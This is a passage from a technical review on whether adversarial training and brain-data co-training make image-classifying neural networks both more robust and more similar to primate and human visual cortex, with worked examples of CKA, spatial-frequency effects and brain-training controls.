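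The V1 match, the V2 match and robust accuracy therefore all rose together without adversarial training, as one would expect if a third property produces both brain match and robustness. But the gain in robustness was small. The networks trained with strong blur still misclassified four images in five at the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, whereas the adversarially trained networks of the 2020 study lost little accuracy under attacks that weak. Jang and Tong did not attack any adversarially trained networks, so we can't tell from their results whether a given gain in V1 score comes with as much robustness under blur training as under adversarial training. They also compared only averages. A more direct test of the link would be to check whether the architectures that gained most in V1 predictivity also gained most in robustness, though eight architectures would give only a rough answer.

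The benefit may also be limited to convolutional networks. Jang and Tong repeated the training with three vision transformers. Blur improved their match to human brain scans and their accuracy on degraded photographs, but not their prediction of individual neurons' responses in monkeys.

### Coarse detail as the common cause

Blur-trained networks, adversarially trained networks and LCL-V2 all prefer coarser detail than standard networks do. Blur training lowered the spatial frequencies that units respond to most, and Kong and colleagues had found a similar shift after adversarial training. Parthasarathy and colleagues saw more coarse first-layer filters in LCL-V2 and the adversarially trained AlexNet than in the standard AlexNet. A preference for coarse detail could therefore explain the V1 match in all three cases, and perhaps the robustness too.

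The argument is that relying on low spatial frequencies would help against attacks because natural images vary most at those frequencies. Suppose, as an invented example, that cats and dogs differ by 10 units on some coarse feature and by 1 unit on a fine one. If a classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, an attacker has to change an image by 5 units to cross it on the coarse feature but only 0.5 on the fine one, which is much easier to hide.

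Li and colleagues tested this on 17 CIFAR-10 networks, seven adversarially trained and six standard. They computed the smallest perturbation that made each network choose a given wrong label. Perturbations that contained more coarse detail had to be larger. A network with a fixed blurring layer in front was also harder to attack than the standard networks.

Their results for networks trained on V1 recordings fit less neatly. Training a VGG-19 to also predict monkey V1 responses made it more robust, raising the average smallest perturbation by 37%, from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255. But the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lay fell only from 0.316 to 0.306 of the sampling frequency, well within the spread between images. The team also tested hybrid images, which combined the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and found a modest shift towards coarse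 detail, so how far the network's frequency preference changed depends on the measure.

Other experiments show that a network can rely on coarse detail and still be easy to attack. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), networks trained on images without fine detail relied on coarse detail, as adversarially trained ones do, yet had no resistance to a 20-step PGD attack. Li and colleagues' blurring layer may have helped because it stays in place during the attack and weakens fine perturbations whatever the network has learned. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) warned that removing fine detail does not make a network robust, because an attacker can look for errors in the coarse detail instead. Adversarially trained networks are weakest against the coarse and middle frequencies of a perturbation, and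 standard networks against the middle and fine ones, according to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025).

Robustness does not require a preference for coarse detail. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, depending on the dataset, training constraints that covered other frequency ranges could also improve robustness.

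In the cat and dog example, the two animals may differ by 10 units on some coarse features and by 1 unit on others. Training on blurred images pushes a network towards coarse features, but not specifically towards those with large differences. Adversarial training penalises reliance on small differences at any frequency, which would explain why it gives much more robustness than blur does.

In *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, a poster abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's May 2026 meeting, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effects of frequency preference. They used filtered images and noise that masked chosen frequency bands to push networks towards coarse detail, or towards the middle band that people need to recognise objects. None of these changes made the networks more robust or their activity more like that of the human brain.

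Shao and colleagues report a slightly weaker result in their full paper, the modest gain from coarse detail described earlier. One condition used Jang and Tong's mixture of blur widths, and another used the width that had worked best for Li and colleagues. Both made networks at most slightly more robust, and ordinary blurring, used instead of scrambling the unwanted frequencies, gave no gain. Training towards the coarse and middle bands together produced a frequency profile closer to that of the robust, brain-trained networks, but made the networks easier to attack than standard ones. Coarse detail does contribute something, because scrambling only the coarsest band in the training images lowered robustness more than scrambling the middle band did.

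These results seem to conflict with the gains that Jang and Tong measured. The networks differed (Shao and colleagues used ResNet-18s, 50 image categories and colour images), but the attack budgets may matter more. Shao and colleagues used $L_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, the smallest of which is about four times Jang and Tong's. A gain that exists only under the weakest attacks would appear in Jang and Tong's study but not in Shao and colleagues'. The 2020 and 2022 correlations with V1 also come from attacks as small as Jang and Tong's, so a preference for coarse detail could still explain part of them even if it does little against stronger attacks.

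The comparison with the brain has a similar gap. Even for V1, Shao and colleagues compared human brain scans with the last layer before the classifier, whereas a V1 score normally comes from the layer that matches V1 best, usually an early one. Their finding that frequency training brought little similarity to V1 is therefore compatible with Jang and Tong's finding of better predictions for V1 neurons. Testing the common cause properly would require measuring early-layer predictivity and robust accuracy, at attack budgets from 1/1020 to 4/255, in the same frequency-trained networks.

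## Macaque V4 and images unlike the fitting set

The V1 and V2 studies tested each readout on the same kind of image used to fit it. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, also tested readouts on synthetic patterns unlike any image in the fitting set. They compared 38 networks against neurons in macaque V4. On pictures of objects, networks with higher robust accuracy predicted V4 better. This trend disappeared on the synthetic patterns, although the five best predictors were still adversarially trained networks.

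### Two kinds of picture

The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which three macaques saw 640 greyscale pictures. Each picture showed a computer-rendered object, such as a boat, a chair or a face, at a random position, size and angle over an unrelated photograph. Ren and Bashivan call these pictures naturalistic. The monkeys also saw synthetic patterns designed to make particular neurons fire strongly, sometimes while keeping neighbouring neurons quiet. To make a pattern, the experimenters fitted a readout from AlexNet to predict a neuron's response, then altered an image until the predicted response was high. The patterns contain curves and textures but no recognisable objects.

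Ren and Bashivan used partial least squares to fit a readout for each neuron on the naturalistic pictures, and picked the network layer that worked best on those pictures. They then used these readouts, without refitting, to predict the responses to the synthetic patterns. The score is the median correlation across neurons.

The 38 networks scored between 0.68 and 0.84 on held-out naturalistic pictures and between 0.35 and 0.61 on the synthetic patterns. Noise in the recordings can't explain the drop, because the team kept only neurons with a reliability above 0.7, for which a perfect model would reach a correlation of at least $\sqrt{0.7}$, or 0.84. With a standard ResNet-50, 85% of neurons had a correlation above 0.6 on naturalistic pictures, but only 38% did on synthetic patterns.

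Ren and Bashivan also fitted the ResNet-50's readout on the synthetic patterns instead. It then predicted responses to synthetic patterns better but hardly worked on naturalistic pictures. The network's activations therefore contain enough information to predict V4 fairly well within either set, but the weights that work for one set don't work for the other. A likely reason is that fitting determines the weights only for the ways in which activity varies over the fitting images. A very different image can change the activations in other ways, for which the weights are poorly constrained.

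For many neurons, the ResNet-50's first layer predicted responses to naturalistic pictures almost as well as its best layer did. Later layers often predicted responses to the synthetic patterns much better than the first layer did, so a good score on naturalistic pictures doesn't show that a network computes the features that drive a V4 neuron.

The same problem arises elsewhere in the ventral stream and with much smaller changes to the images. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) reports that every architecture and layer tested predicted neural responses less well when the test images differed from the fitting images only in a simple attribute such as hue.

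### Recognition accuracy and robust accuracy

Ren and Bashivan had expected that networks which recognise objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture would also predict neurons on unfamiliar pictures. They tested 33 of the networks (the other five had no ImageNet classifier) on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four harder sets:

- paintings, embroidery and other renditions of objects;
- photographs that a ResNet-50 consistently gets wrong;
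- sketches;
- photographs damaged by noise, blur, weather effects or compression.

Accuracy on these sets did not correlate significantly with V4 predictivity for either kind of image. The correlation closest to significance was between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and V4 predictivity for synthetic images (p = 0.07, or a correlation of about 0.32). With only 33 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

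Robust accuracy did better. Averaged over PGD attacks at several $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets, it correlated significantly with V4 predictivity on naturalistic pictures, mainly because of the smallest budgets. Differences in clean accuracy can't explain this, since ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to the naturalistic score (p = 0.46). The result agrees with the larger survey by Hoak and colleagues, in which V4 benchmarks were among the neural benchmarks most strongly correlated with robustness at small budgets.

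On the synthetic patterns, robust accuracy did not correlate significantly with V4 predictivity. Yet most of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted responses to these patterns better than the standard ResNet-50, and the five best of the 38 networks were all among the 12 trained adversarially. If adversarial training made no difference, this would happen about once in 630 tries. The actual chance is higher because the 12 share an architecture and mostly a training recipe, so they tend to score alike.

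Ren and Bashivan found a significant correlation between robustness and neural predictivity on naturalistic pictures, and in their discussion they call adversarial robustness the only measure that predicted the naturalistic score. This seems to contradict their abstract, where they write that the degree of robustness did not predict neural predictivity. But that sentence is about how well networks generalise, so it appears to refer to the synthetic patterns.

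### A group difference without a trend

Adversarially trained networks can be better as a group even if the more robust among them are no better than the less robust. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone trains one architecture six times, first normally and then with five increasing perturbation budgets:

| Training budget | Robust accuracy | Score on synthetic patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.48 |
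| Very small | 15% | 0.54 |
| Small | 30% | 0.58 |
| Medium | 45% | 0.56 |
| Large | 55% | 0.52 |
| Very large | 60% | 0.49 |

All five adversarially trained networks beat the standard one, but the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.03. The gain in predictivity comes early and then shrinks, while robust accuracy keeps rising.

Variation in scores among the standard networks can also hide a difference between them and the adversarially trained networks. Ren and Bashivan found that Momentum Contrast, which trains a network without labels, substantially raised the synthetic score in ResNets of three depths. Deeper and wider networks also tended to score higher. With 12 adversarially trained networks out of 33, the two groups would have to differ in predictivity by about three quarters of a standard deviation for the correlation to be significant, even if all the networks within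 each group were equally robust.

### The best training budget is in the middle

The pattern in the invented table resembles what Ren and Bashivan measured. They compared nine ResNet-50s that differed only in the $L_2$ budget used in training, from 0.01 to 5. V4 predictivity rose with the budget up to an intermediate value, then fell. For a closer comparison with the standard ResNet-50, they chose the network trained at 0.25, a budget that would change each colour value by about a sixth of a level if spread evenly. On naturalistic pictures, this network predicted nearly all neurons slightly better than the standard one. On synthetic patterns, the gains were more uneven, and large for a subset of neurons.

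This could explain why only the small attack budgets produced a correlation on naturalistic images. A network trained at 0.25 clearly outperforms a standard network under a very weak attack. Under a strong attack, both fail on most images, and only networks trained at large budgets, which are past the peak in V4 predictivity, have high accuracy.

The curve's shape also agrees with the comparison of V1 models in which larger training budgets worsened the match, but not with the plateau that Kong and colleagues saw.

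Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found something similar in a task with no neurons. They froze ImageNet networks and fitted a linear classifier on top for each of 12 other image sets, much like a neural readout that predicts labels instead of firing rates. The best adversarially trained network usually beat the standard one, but the best training budget depended on the images. It was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times smaller for most of the other sets.

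Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between categories are. Suppose two categories differ only in the value of one pixel, by an amount $\delta$. Adversarial training at budget $\varepsilon$ teaches a network to ignore any change smaller than $\varepsilon$, so if $\delta < \varepsilon$ the network can't tell the categories apart. Enlarging CIFAR's tiny images for an ImageNet network spreads each original pixel over many new ones, which makes the differences between categories larger. When they shrank all 12 sets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, the curves of accuracy against budget became much more alike.

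If the same reasoning applies to V4, a small budget removes the model's sensitivity to detail that V4 neurons ignore, while a large budget also removes sensitivity to detail that they respond to. The position of the peak would then depend on both V4 and the pictures shown to the monkeys. Neither study tested this explanation on neurons.

The peak and the group advantage both need some caution. The error bars in the V4 study show how much the scores varied when the team repeated the analysis, not when someone retrained the network. The results also changed between two versions of the work. *Do better object recognition models improve the generalization gap in neural predictivity?* (Ren and Bashivan, 2022), a conference abstract, reported that adversarially trained networks predicted V4 consistently worse than other networks on both kinds of picture. These networks did have a smaller gap between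 the two scores, but that is weak evidence of a better model, because lowering the naturalistic score also narrows the gap. The 2024 paper is the fuller account and should take precedence, but the reversal suggests that the advantage depends on the choice of networks or on details of the analysis.

Yerxa and colleagues provide a partial check with other V4 neurons. Their adversarially trained AlexNet was significantly better than the standard one in V1 and V2, but they don't say this about V4.

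### The transformer that led the V4 ranking

In early 2022 a vision transformer came first in V4 and second overall in Brain-Score's competition. *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer* (Berrios and Deza, 2022) describes the network, a CrossViT, which processes an image in two streams at different resolutions and lets them exchange information. Berrios and Deza started from a version already trained on ImageNet and continued training it on images rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and perturbed with a one-step attack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255.

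They also submitted versions trained with only one of the additions. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255.

| Added training | V4 score | Clean accuracy | One attack step | Twenty attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 83.1% | 48.3% | 6.6% |
| Rotation | 0.495 | 79.2% | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.508 | 64.6% | 62.3% | 4.2% |
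| Both | 0.514 | 73.5% | 65.1% | 64.8% |

The unmodified CrossViT already had most of the V4 score that the modified versions reached, and it scored slightly higher than an adversarially trained VOneNet (0.471). Adversarial training alone added 0.030 and rotation alone added 0.017. Combining rotation with adversarial training added only 0.006 more than adversarial training alone. Rotation had a larger effect on the behavioural score, raising it from 0.500 to 0.547. Adversarial training alone lowered that score to 0.441, while the two together raised it to 0.562.

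The attack results show more clearly than any of the correlations that networks with similar V4 scores can differ greatly in robustness. The network with adversarial training alone resisted the one-step attack but almost always failed against twenty steps, where it was no more robust than the unmodified CrossViT. It had probably learned to make the one-step attack ineffective, which is a form of gradient masking. The network with both additions kept 64.8% accuracy against the same twenty steps, yet the two networks had nearly the same V4 score, 0.508 and 0.514. Training on perturbed images apparently raised the V4 score even when it failed to make the network robust.

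Berrios and Deza repeated the combined training on four plain vision transformers. The V4 score rose in all four, by 0.004 to 0.072. The largest gain is doubtful because two of the four have identical published scores in V2, V4 and IT, which looks like a copying error. The V1 score fell in three of the four. The matched pairs that Kong and colleagues examined most closely were all convolutional networks, so the V1 benefit of adversarial training may not extend to transformers. But Brain-Score's V1 score also includes many comparisons of tuning, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions of neural responses.

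The V4 result provides little evidence about whether CrossViT is organised like the ventral stream. Berrios and Deza tried every layer and kept the best for each brain area, which was the same layer for V1, V2 and V4.

### Human brain responses to unfamiliar images

In a May 2026 conference poster, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues compared 70 ImageNet networks with functional MRI scans of people looking at natural and synthetic images. They scored the match with representational similarity analysis.

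Choksi and colleagues measured effective robustness, not resistance to adversarial attacks. Effective robustness is how much better a network does on unusual images than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For example, if networks with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically reach 40% on sketches, one of them that reaches 46% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Networks with higher effective robustness to changes in texture matched V1 and V2 better, whether the scans recorded responses to natural or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, the match correlated with robustness only for synthetic images. Ren and Bashivan found the opposite in macaque V4, where robust accuracy correlated with predictivity on naturalistic images but not on synthetic ones. The two studies differ in species, recording method, scoring method and definition of robustness, so they don't directly contradict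 each other. Both show that whether a correlation appears in V4 can depend on the choice of images.

Predictivity can also vary with the kind of image within a single dataset. Yerxa and colleagues used V4 recordings of responses to images ranging from intact photographs to pure texture. The experimenters had scrambled each photograph within windows of increasing size while keeping its local texture statistics. Predictivity fell sharply for standard, adversarially trained and layerwise-trained networks alike once the windows were wider than 1.6 degrees, so unfamiliar images don't always favour the adversarially trained network.

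Images or sounds chosen to make two models disagree are more informative than ones that are merely unusual. Ren and Bashivan found that networks with nearly identical V4 scores could make quite different predictions for individual pictures, which an average score hides. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, used such differences to study human hearing. They synthesised sounds for which a standard and an adversarially trained network predicted different brain responses, then played the sounds to people during functional MRI. The adversarially trained network predicted the responses substantially better in every region of auditory cortex they tested. Natural sounds did not reveal this difference between the networks.

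## Training networks to match IT recordings

Most of the correlations so far come from networks that differ in many ways besides their match to the brain, so they can't show whether a closer match makes a network harder to attack. Several teams have tested this more directly by training networks to match brain recordings while they learn to classify images, then attacking the trained networks.

### The IT experiment

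In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained a network to match recordings from macaque IT. They started from CORnet-S, whose four blocks are named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. Their earlier VOneNet had a fixed, hand-built V1, whereas this network learned the match from data. According to the review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the recordings covered the responses of 188 IT neurons to 2,880 greyscale pictures. The pictures came from the HVM set, which shows computer-rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds, much like the pictures in the V4 study.

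The training used a joint loss. In its simplest form, such a loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \text{CKA}(X, Y)\big)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $X$ holds the activations of a network layer (one row per image, one column per unit), and $Y$ holds the neurons' responses to the same images. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match to the brain counts. CKA, or centered kernel alignment, measures the match:

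$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here each column of $X$ and $Y$ has its mean subtracted, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the layer's responses and the neurons' responses have the same pattern of similarity between images, and 0 when no unit in the layer is correlated with any of the neurons.

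Suppose there are four pictures: a dog by day, a dog by night, a boat by day and a boat by night. A layer has one unit, which responds to them with 1, 1, −1 and −1, in that order, and so separates dogs from boats. The recordings contain one neuron with the same responses and a second with responses 1, −1, 1 and −1, which separates day from night. The numerator of CKA is 4² + 0² = 16 and the denominator is 4 × √(4² + 4²), or about 22.6, so CKA is about 0.71. Adding a second unit with the same responses as the second neuron would raise CKA to 1.

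Unlike neural predictivity, CKA falls when a layer contains units that don't resemble any neuron, so training on CKA changes the whole layer. For the same reason, a network could have a high IT predictivity score without a high CKA.

The review lists the gains in accuracy under PGD, compared with the baseline network:

| Test images | Attack budget | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HVM | $L_\infty$, 0.001 | 20.9 |
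| HVM | $L_2$, 0.25 | 13.3 |
| COCO photographs | $L_\infty$, 0.002 | 11.1 |
| COCO photographs | $L_2$, 0.2 | 9.6 |

COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, so the gain carried over to images quite unlike those the monkeys saw. The training also made the network behave more like humans, as *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) notes in its survey of work that uses neural data in training.

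The two $L_\infty$ budgets are about one and two times the 1/1020 used in the V1 studies. For comparison, adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 36 points on the wider panel of attacks in the 2020 study. That panel used ImageNet photographs and included stronger attacks, so the 36 and 21 points are only roughly comparable.

### A robust teacher in simulation

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that most studies that train on brain data compare the result only with ordinary networks. The review therefore includes a simulation that directly compares matching a robust system with adversarial training. An adversarially trained teacher network stands in for the brain. A student network learns the teacher's labels, and a second loss pulls the similarity matrices of its three convolutional layers towards the teacher's. Training uses the teacher's responses only to clean inputs,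 just as the IT recordings covered only clean pictures.

The task was MNIST-1D, a synthetic dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. With the smallest training set and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.16, the student reached 45% accuracy under attack from labels alone, 62% with the similarity loss and 68% with adversarial training. Matching a robust teacher on clean inputs gave about three quarters of the accuracy gain from adversarial training. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone, and the review estimates that doubling the computation spent on adversarial training would give a similar gain.

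This simulation is close to a best case for brain data, because the teacher was robust by construction and the student was trained on its exact activity. When the simulation moved to CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activations, the gain shrank and then disappeared. Real neurons are noisy, and 188 of them are a tiny sample of IT. The early experiment with mouse V1 had the same difficulty. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) reports that a similarity matrix computed from the raw recordings did not give the same resistance to noise as one computed from a model fitted to them.

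### Scrambled and artificial targets

If a network trained to match IT recordings is more robust than an ordinary network, the brain data may not be the reason. Any second training target restricts what a network can learn, and that alone might help. The usual control is to shuffle the neural data so that each image is paired with the response to a different image. The targets then have realistic statistics but contain no information about the image.

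In the mouse experiment, shuffled targets made the network somewhat more resistant to noise, but less so than real ones. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) used recordings from V1 of anaesthetised macaques. After 100 passes through the training set, shuffled data had raised accuracy on clean images as much as real data, to within 0.4%, but the network trained on real data did better under adversarial attack. Shuffled data therefore seems able to replace real data for clean accuracy but only partly for robustness.

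Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, explain why meaningless brain data can help. In their model, the task is to predict a number from an input with $d_x$ dimensions, using a weighted sum with true weights $\beta$. The brain responds to only $d_\ell$ of those dimensions. Brain recordings reveal which ones, and a penalty then shrinks the learned weights on all the others. Let $m$ be the length of the part of $\beta$ that lies in the dimensions the brain ignores, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels. With unlimited brain data and a large number of labelled examples, the recordings are worth as much as

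$$v = \frac{\sigma^2 (d_x - d_\ell)^2}{d_x\, m^2}$$

extra labelled examples. Take 100 input dimensions, of which the brain uses 10, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\beta$ of length 1. If the brain's dimensions nearly cover the task ($m = 0.1$), the recordings are worth 8,100 examples. If they miss it completely ($m = 1$), they are still worth 81, because shrinking weights reduces overfitting whatever the reason for shrinking them.

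In this model, brain data helps by showing the learner which dimensions to ignore. This could also protect against attacks, because a perturbation along a dimension the brain ignores has less effect once the network ignores it too. But Lewis and colleagues also prove that adversarial inputs can make the value of brain data negative. This could happen if the inputs vary mostly along a dimension that the task needs but the brain ignores, where the penalty has shrunk a useful weight. The model's numbers don't carry over to real networks, which aren't linear, but it gives a reason to expect some benefit from shuffled data and a larger one from real data.

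Another kind of control replaces the neural target with a meaningful one that uses no brain data. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, revisited the mouse V1 experiment and found that the neural similarity of two images correlated at 0.83 with their pixel similarity. They instead trained networks to give two images aligned responses if their pixel similarity was above 0.8, opposite responses if it was below −0.8, and unrelated responses otherwise. These networks and those trained on neural data were about equally robust to random noise and to two attacks that don't use the network's gradients, one that borrows perturbations computed for another network and one that starts from a large change and gradually reduces it. A third gradient-free attack, SimBA, defeated both kinds of network.

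For mouse V1, then, the neural data added little beyond what the pixels provided. Attias and colleagues didn't test white-box attacks such as PGD, so the two kinds of training might differ in robustness to those. The result also doesn't extend to IT, whose neurons respond to objects and categories more than to pixels. The corresponding control for IT would use a similarity matrix made from category labels, in which any two pictures of dogs count as alike. If that gave the same robustness as the recordings, the benefit would come from grouping images by category, which doesn't require neural recordings.

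### Successive areas of human cortex

The IT experiment used one brain area and weak attacks. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested seven areas of the human brain and included much stronger attacks. The researchers used functional MRI scans from a volunteer who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each area, they trained a ResNet-18 on 8,859 images to predict the scan from the photograph. They then froze these predictors and used them to simulate brain responses to pictures the volunteer had never seen. A second set of ResNet-18s learned to sort ImageNet pictures into 50 categories and, through an additional output layer, to reproduce the simulated responses.

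Networks trained to match V1 or V2 kept more of their accuracy under PGD attacks than ordinary networks did. The gain was larger for V4, larger still for three later areas, and largest for TO, an area at the border of the temporal and occipital lobes. The order was the same under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. Shao and colleagues saw a similar order in three other volunteers.

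The controls were stricter than those in most of this literature. One network learned to match an untrained predictor with random weights. Two others learned to match the V1 or TO responses to the wrong pictures. All three were about as easy to attack as the network trained without brain data, so in this experiment an extra target added almost no robustness unless it carried information about the picture.

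The team also trained five networks with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that makes a network's output change more smoothly as the image changes. At similar levels of smoothness, the brain-trained networks better withstood perturbations generated on an ordinary network. None of the 16 networks in the study was trained adversarially, which is the usual defence, so the results don't show how the two methods compare.

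The ranking of areas is ambiguous evidence about IT. TO had the cleanest scanner signal and the most accurate predictor of the seven areas, so its networks may have done best because their targets contained the least noise. The simulation with noisy teachers gives reason to expect this effect. TO is also sensitive to motion, and neuroscientists sometimes group it with the human motion area MT+, so it isn't a straightforward counterpart of macaque IT.

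Shao and colleagues (2026) tested these networks at $L_\infty$ budgets 4 to 28 times the 1/1020 used in the V1 studies. The advantage of later areas held across five training runs per condition. They also reported that giving networks only the coarse geometry of human responses reproduced the pattern of gains, which makes the missing category-label control more important.

### Co-training with human EEG

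Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. It is much cheaper than implanted electrodes or MRI, but each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many brain areas. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used recordings from 10 people who saw 16,540 photographs of objects in 1,654 categories. They chose 17 electrodes over the back of the head and sampled the signal at 100 time points, from 200 milliseconds before each picture appeared to 800 milliseconds after.

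Each network started as a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with an added branch that predicted the EEG, and both parts were then trained together. The 24 designs differed in the type of branch and in which of the ResNet's four blocks fed it. Training each design separately for 10 people, with three random starting points per person, produced 720 networks.

The attacks were PGD under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The team defined the robustness gain as the difference in accuracy between each network and a ResNet-50 trained only to classify, averaged over a range of budgets. Across designs, gains averaged about 4 points under the two $L_2$ attacks and 2 points under the $L_\infty$ attack. The best design gained 8.0 points under $L_2$ PGD and 4.4 under $L_\infty$. Seven of the ten $L_\infty$ budgets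 were 0.001 or smaller, so the $L_\infty$ gains mostly reflect performance against weak attacks.

Designs that predicted the EEG better also gained more robustness. Guo and colleagues report correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 for the three attacks. These appear to be $R^2$ values, as a figure caption labels them, because the published averages for the 24 designs give a Pearson's $r$ of 0.78, 0.77 and 0.72, which square to 0.61, 0.59 and 0.51. Each correlation uses 24 data points, one per design, because the team first averaged over people and starting points.

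Two features of the analysis could have inflated the correlation. The team tried three lengths of time window and kept the one with the highest correlation, from 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The designs also differ in how much of the network the EEG branch can influence. Nine designs drew on both the third and fourth blocks and tended to do better on both measures, gaining an average of 5.5 points under $L_2$ PGD, compared with 3.5 for the rest. But the correlation is still 0.77 among the other 15 designs, so this difference doesn't explain the result.

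The controls, shuffled EEG and random numbers, also made the network more robust. For the most robust design, real EEG gave the largest gain, but the controls reproduced some of it. The controls for the fMRI networks, by contrast, stayed near the baseline. The two experiments used different brain signals, starting weights and network sizes, so it's hard to say why the controls' results differed.

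The networks best predicted electrodes over the earliest visual areas, at the back of the head, but robustness gains correlated most strongly with how well the networks predicted electrodes slightly further forward, over parieto-occipital cortex. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that later stages of visual processing contribute more to robustness, which would agree with the fMRI ranking. This evidence is suggestive at best, because EEG locates signals poorly, and when every network predicts an electrode well, there is less variation in their scores to correlate with robustness gains.

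### What a dose-response relation adds

Two brain-training studies found something like a dose-response relationship, which supports the idea that brain training improves robustness. In the mouse V1 experiment, resistance to random noise rose continuously as the neural loss received more weight. In the EEG study, designs that had learned the EEG better were more robust.

A relation between robustness and the weight on the neural loss is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks. The networks share an architecture and training procedure and differ only in that weight, so, as in the matched pairs, architecture can't explain differences in their robustness. The experimenter sets the weight, so robustness can't be its cause.

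But training a network harder to match IT recordings changes more than its brain-likeness score. It may also smooth the network's output, lower its clean accuracy or shift the spatial frequencies it relies on, and any of these could explain the added robustness. The fMRI-trained networks are a reason for caution, since their reliance on a middle band of frequencies correlated almost perfectly with their robustness but did not cause it.

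Even if learning to match IT does cause robustness, a network that happens to have a high IT score need not be robust. Suppose a network's IT score is the sum of two parts. Part $a$ reflects how stable its responses are to small changes in the image, and part $b$ reflects how well it groups objects into categories. Only $a$ affects robustness. Training on IT recordings raises $a$ in steps, and robustness rises with the score each time. Ordinary networks might differ little in $a$ (a standard deviation of 0.01) and more in $b$ (0.05). If the two parts are unrelated, the correlation between score and robustness across these networks is

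$$r = \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.20$$

The same score would follow robustness closely in the training experiment and hardly at all in a survey.

Real IT scores seem to behave this way. More accurate ImageNet networks tend to match IT better, yet standard networks of any accuracy fail under moderately strong attacks. When Shao and colleagues compared similarity matrices, even their baseline network resembled TO more than it resembled V1 or V4. They suggest this is because TO groups images by category, as a classifier learns to do. Robustness can also rise without a better match to IT. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary ones.

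## Adversarially trained networks compared with high-level visual cortex

Adversarial training tends to improve a convolutional network's match to V1 neurons, and adversarial training with a small budget also improves the match to V4 neurons. For IT and the human areas like it, the effect depends on the measure. Linear prediction of brain responses improves little or not at all. Prince, Livingstone and Konkle (2025) found that a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one predicted macaque IT responses to natural images about equally well, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports similar accuracy for high-level human areas. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of models fitted to human brain scans.

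Other measures give clearer but conflicting answers. Adversarially trained networks match a monkey's brain no better than standard networks do in how they sort pictures into categories, but human brain scans predict their activity better than that of standard networks.

### Decision variable correlation

Decision variable correlation (DVC) compares how two observers separate one category of picture from another, where an observer is either a set of recorded neurons or a layer of a network. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei applied it to V4 and IT recordings from two macaques, with about 100 neurons from each. The monkeys saw 3,200 pictures of computer-rendered objects, 400 from each of eight categories. The method has five steps:

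1. Reduce each observer's responses to 25 principal components. A network layer can hold millions of values, and with so few pictures many different axes would separate two categories equally well. Two identical systems could then end up with different axes.
2. Take two categories, such as chairs and tables, and use linear discriminant analysis to find the axis that separates them best. This axis makes the gap between the category averages large compared with the spread inside each category.
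3. Project every picture onto the axis. The resulting number is the picture's decision variable. A chair that lands near the middle is one that the observer could almost take for a table.
4. Correlate the two observers' numbers over the chairs alone, then over the tables alone. Pooling the categories would make any two accurate observers look alike, because both would put chairs on one side and tables on the other. Eight categories make 28 pairs and therefore 56 correlations, which the researchers average.
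5. Correct for noise.

For the correction, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two random halves and compute decision variables from each half. Then

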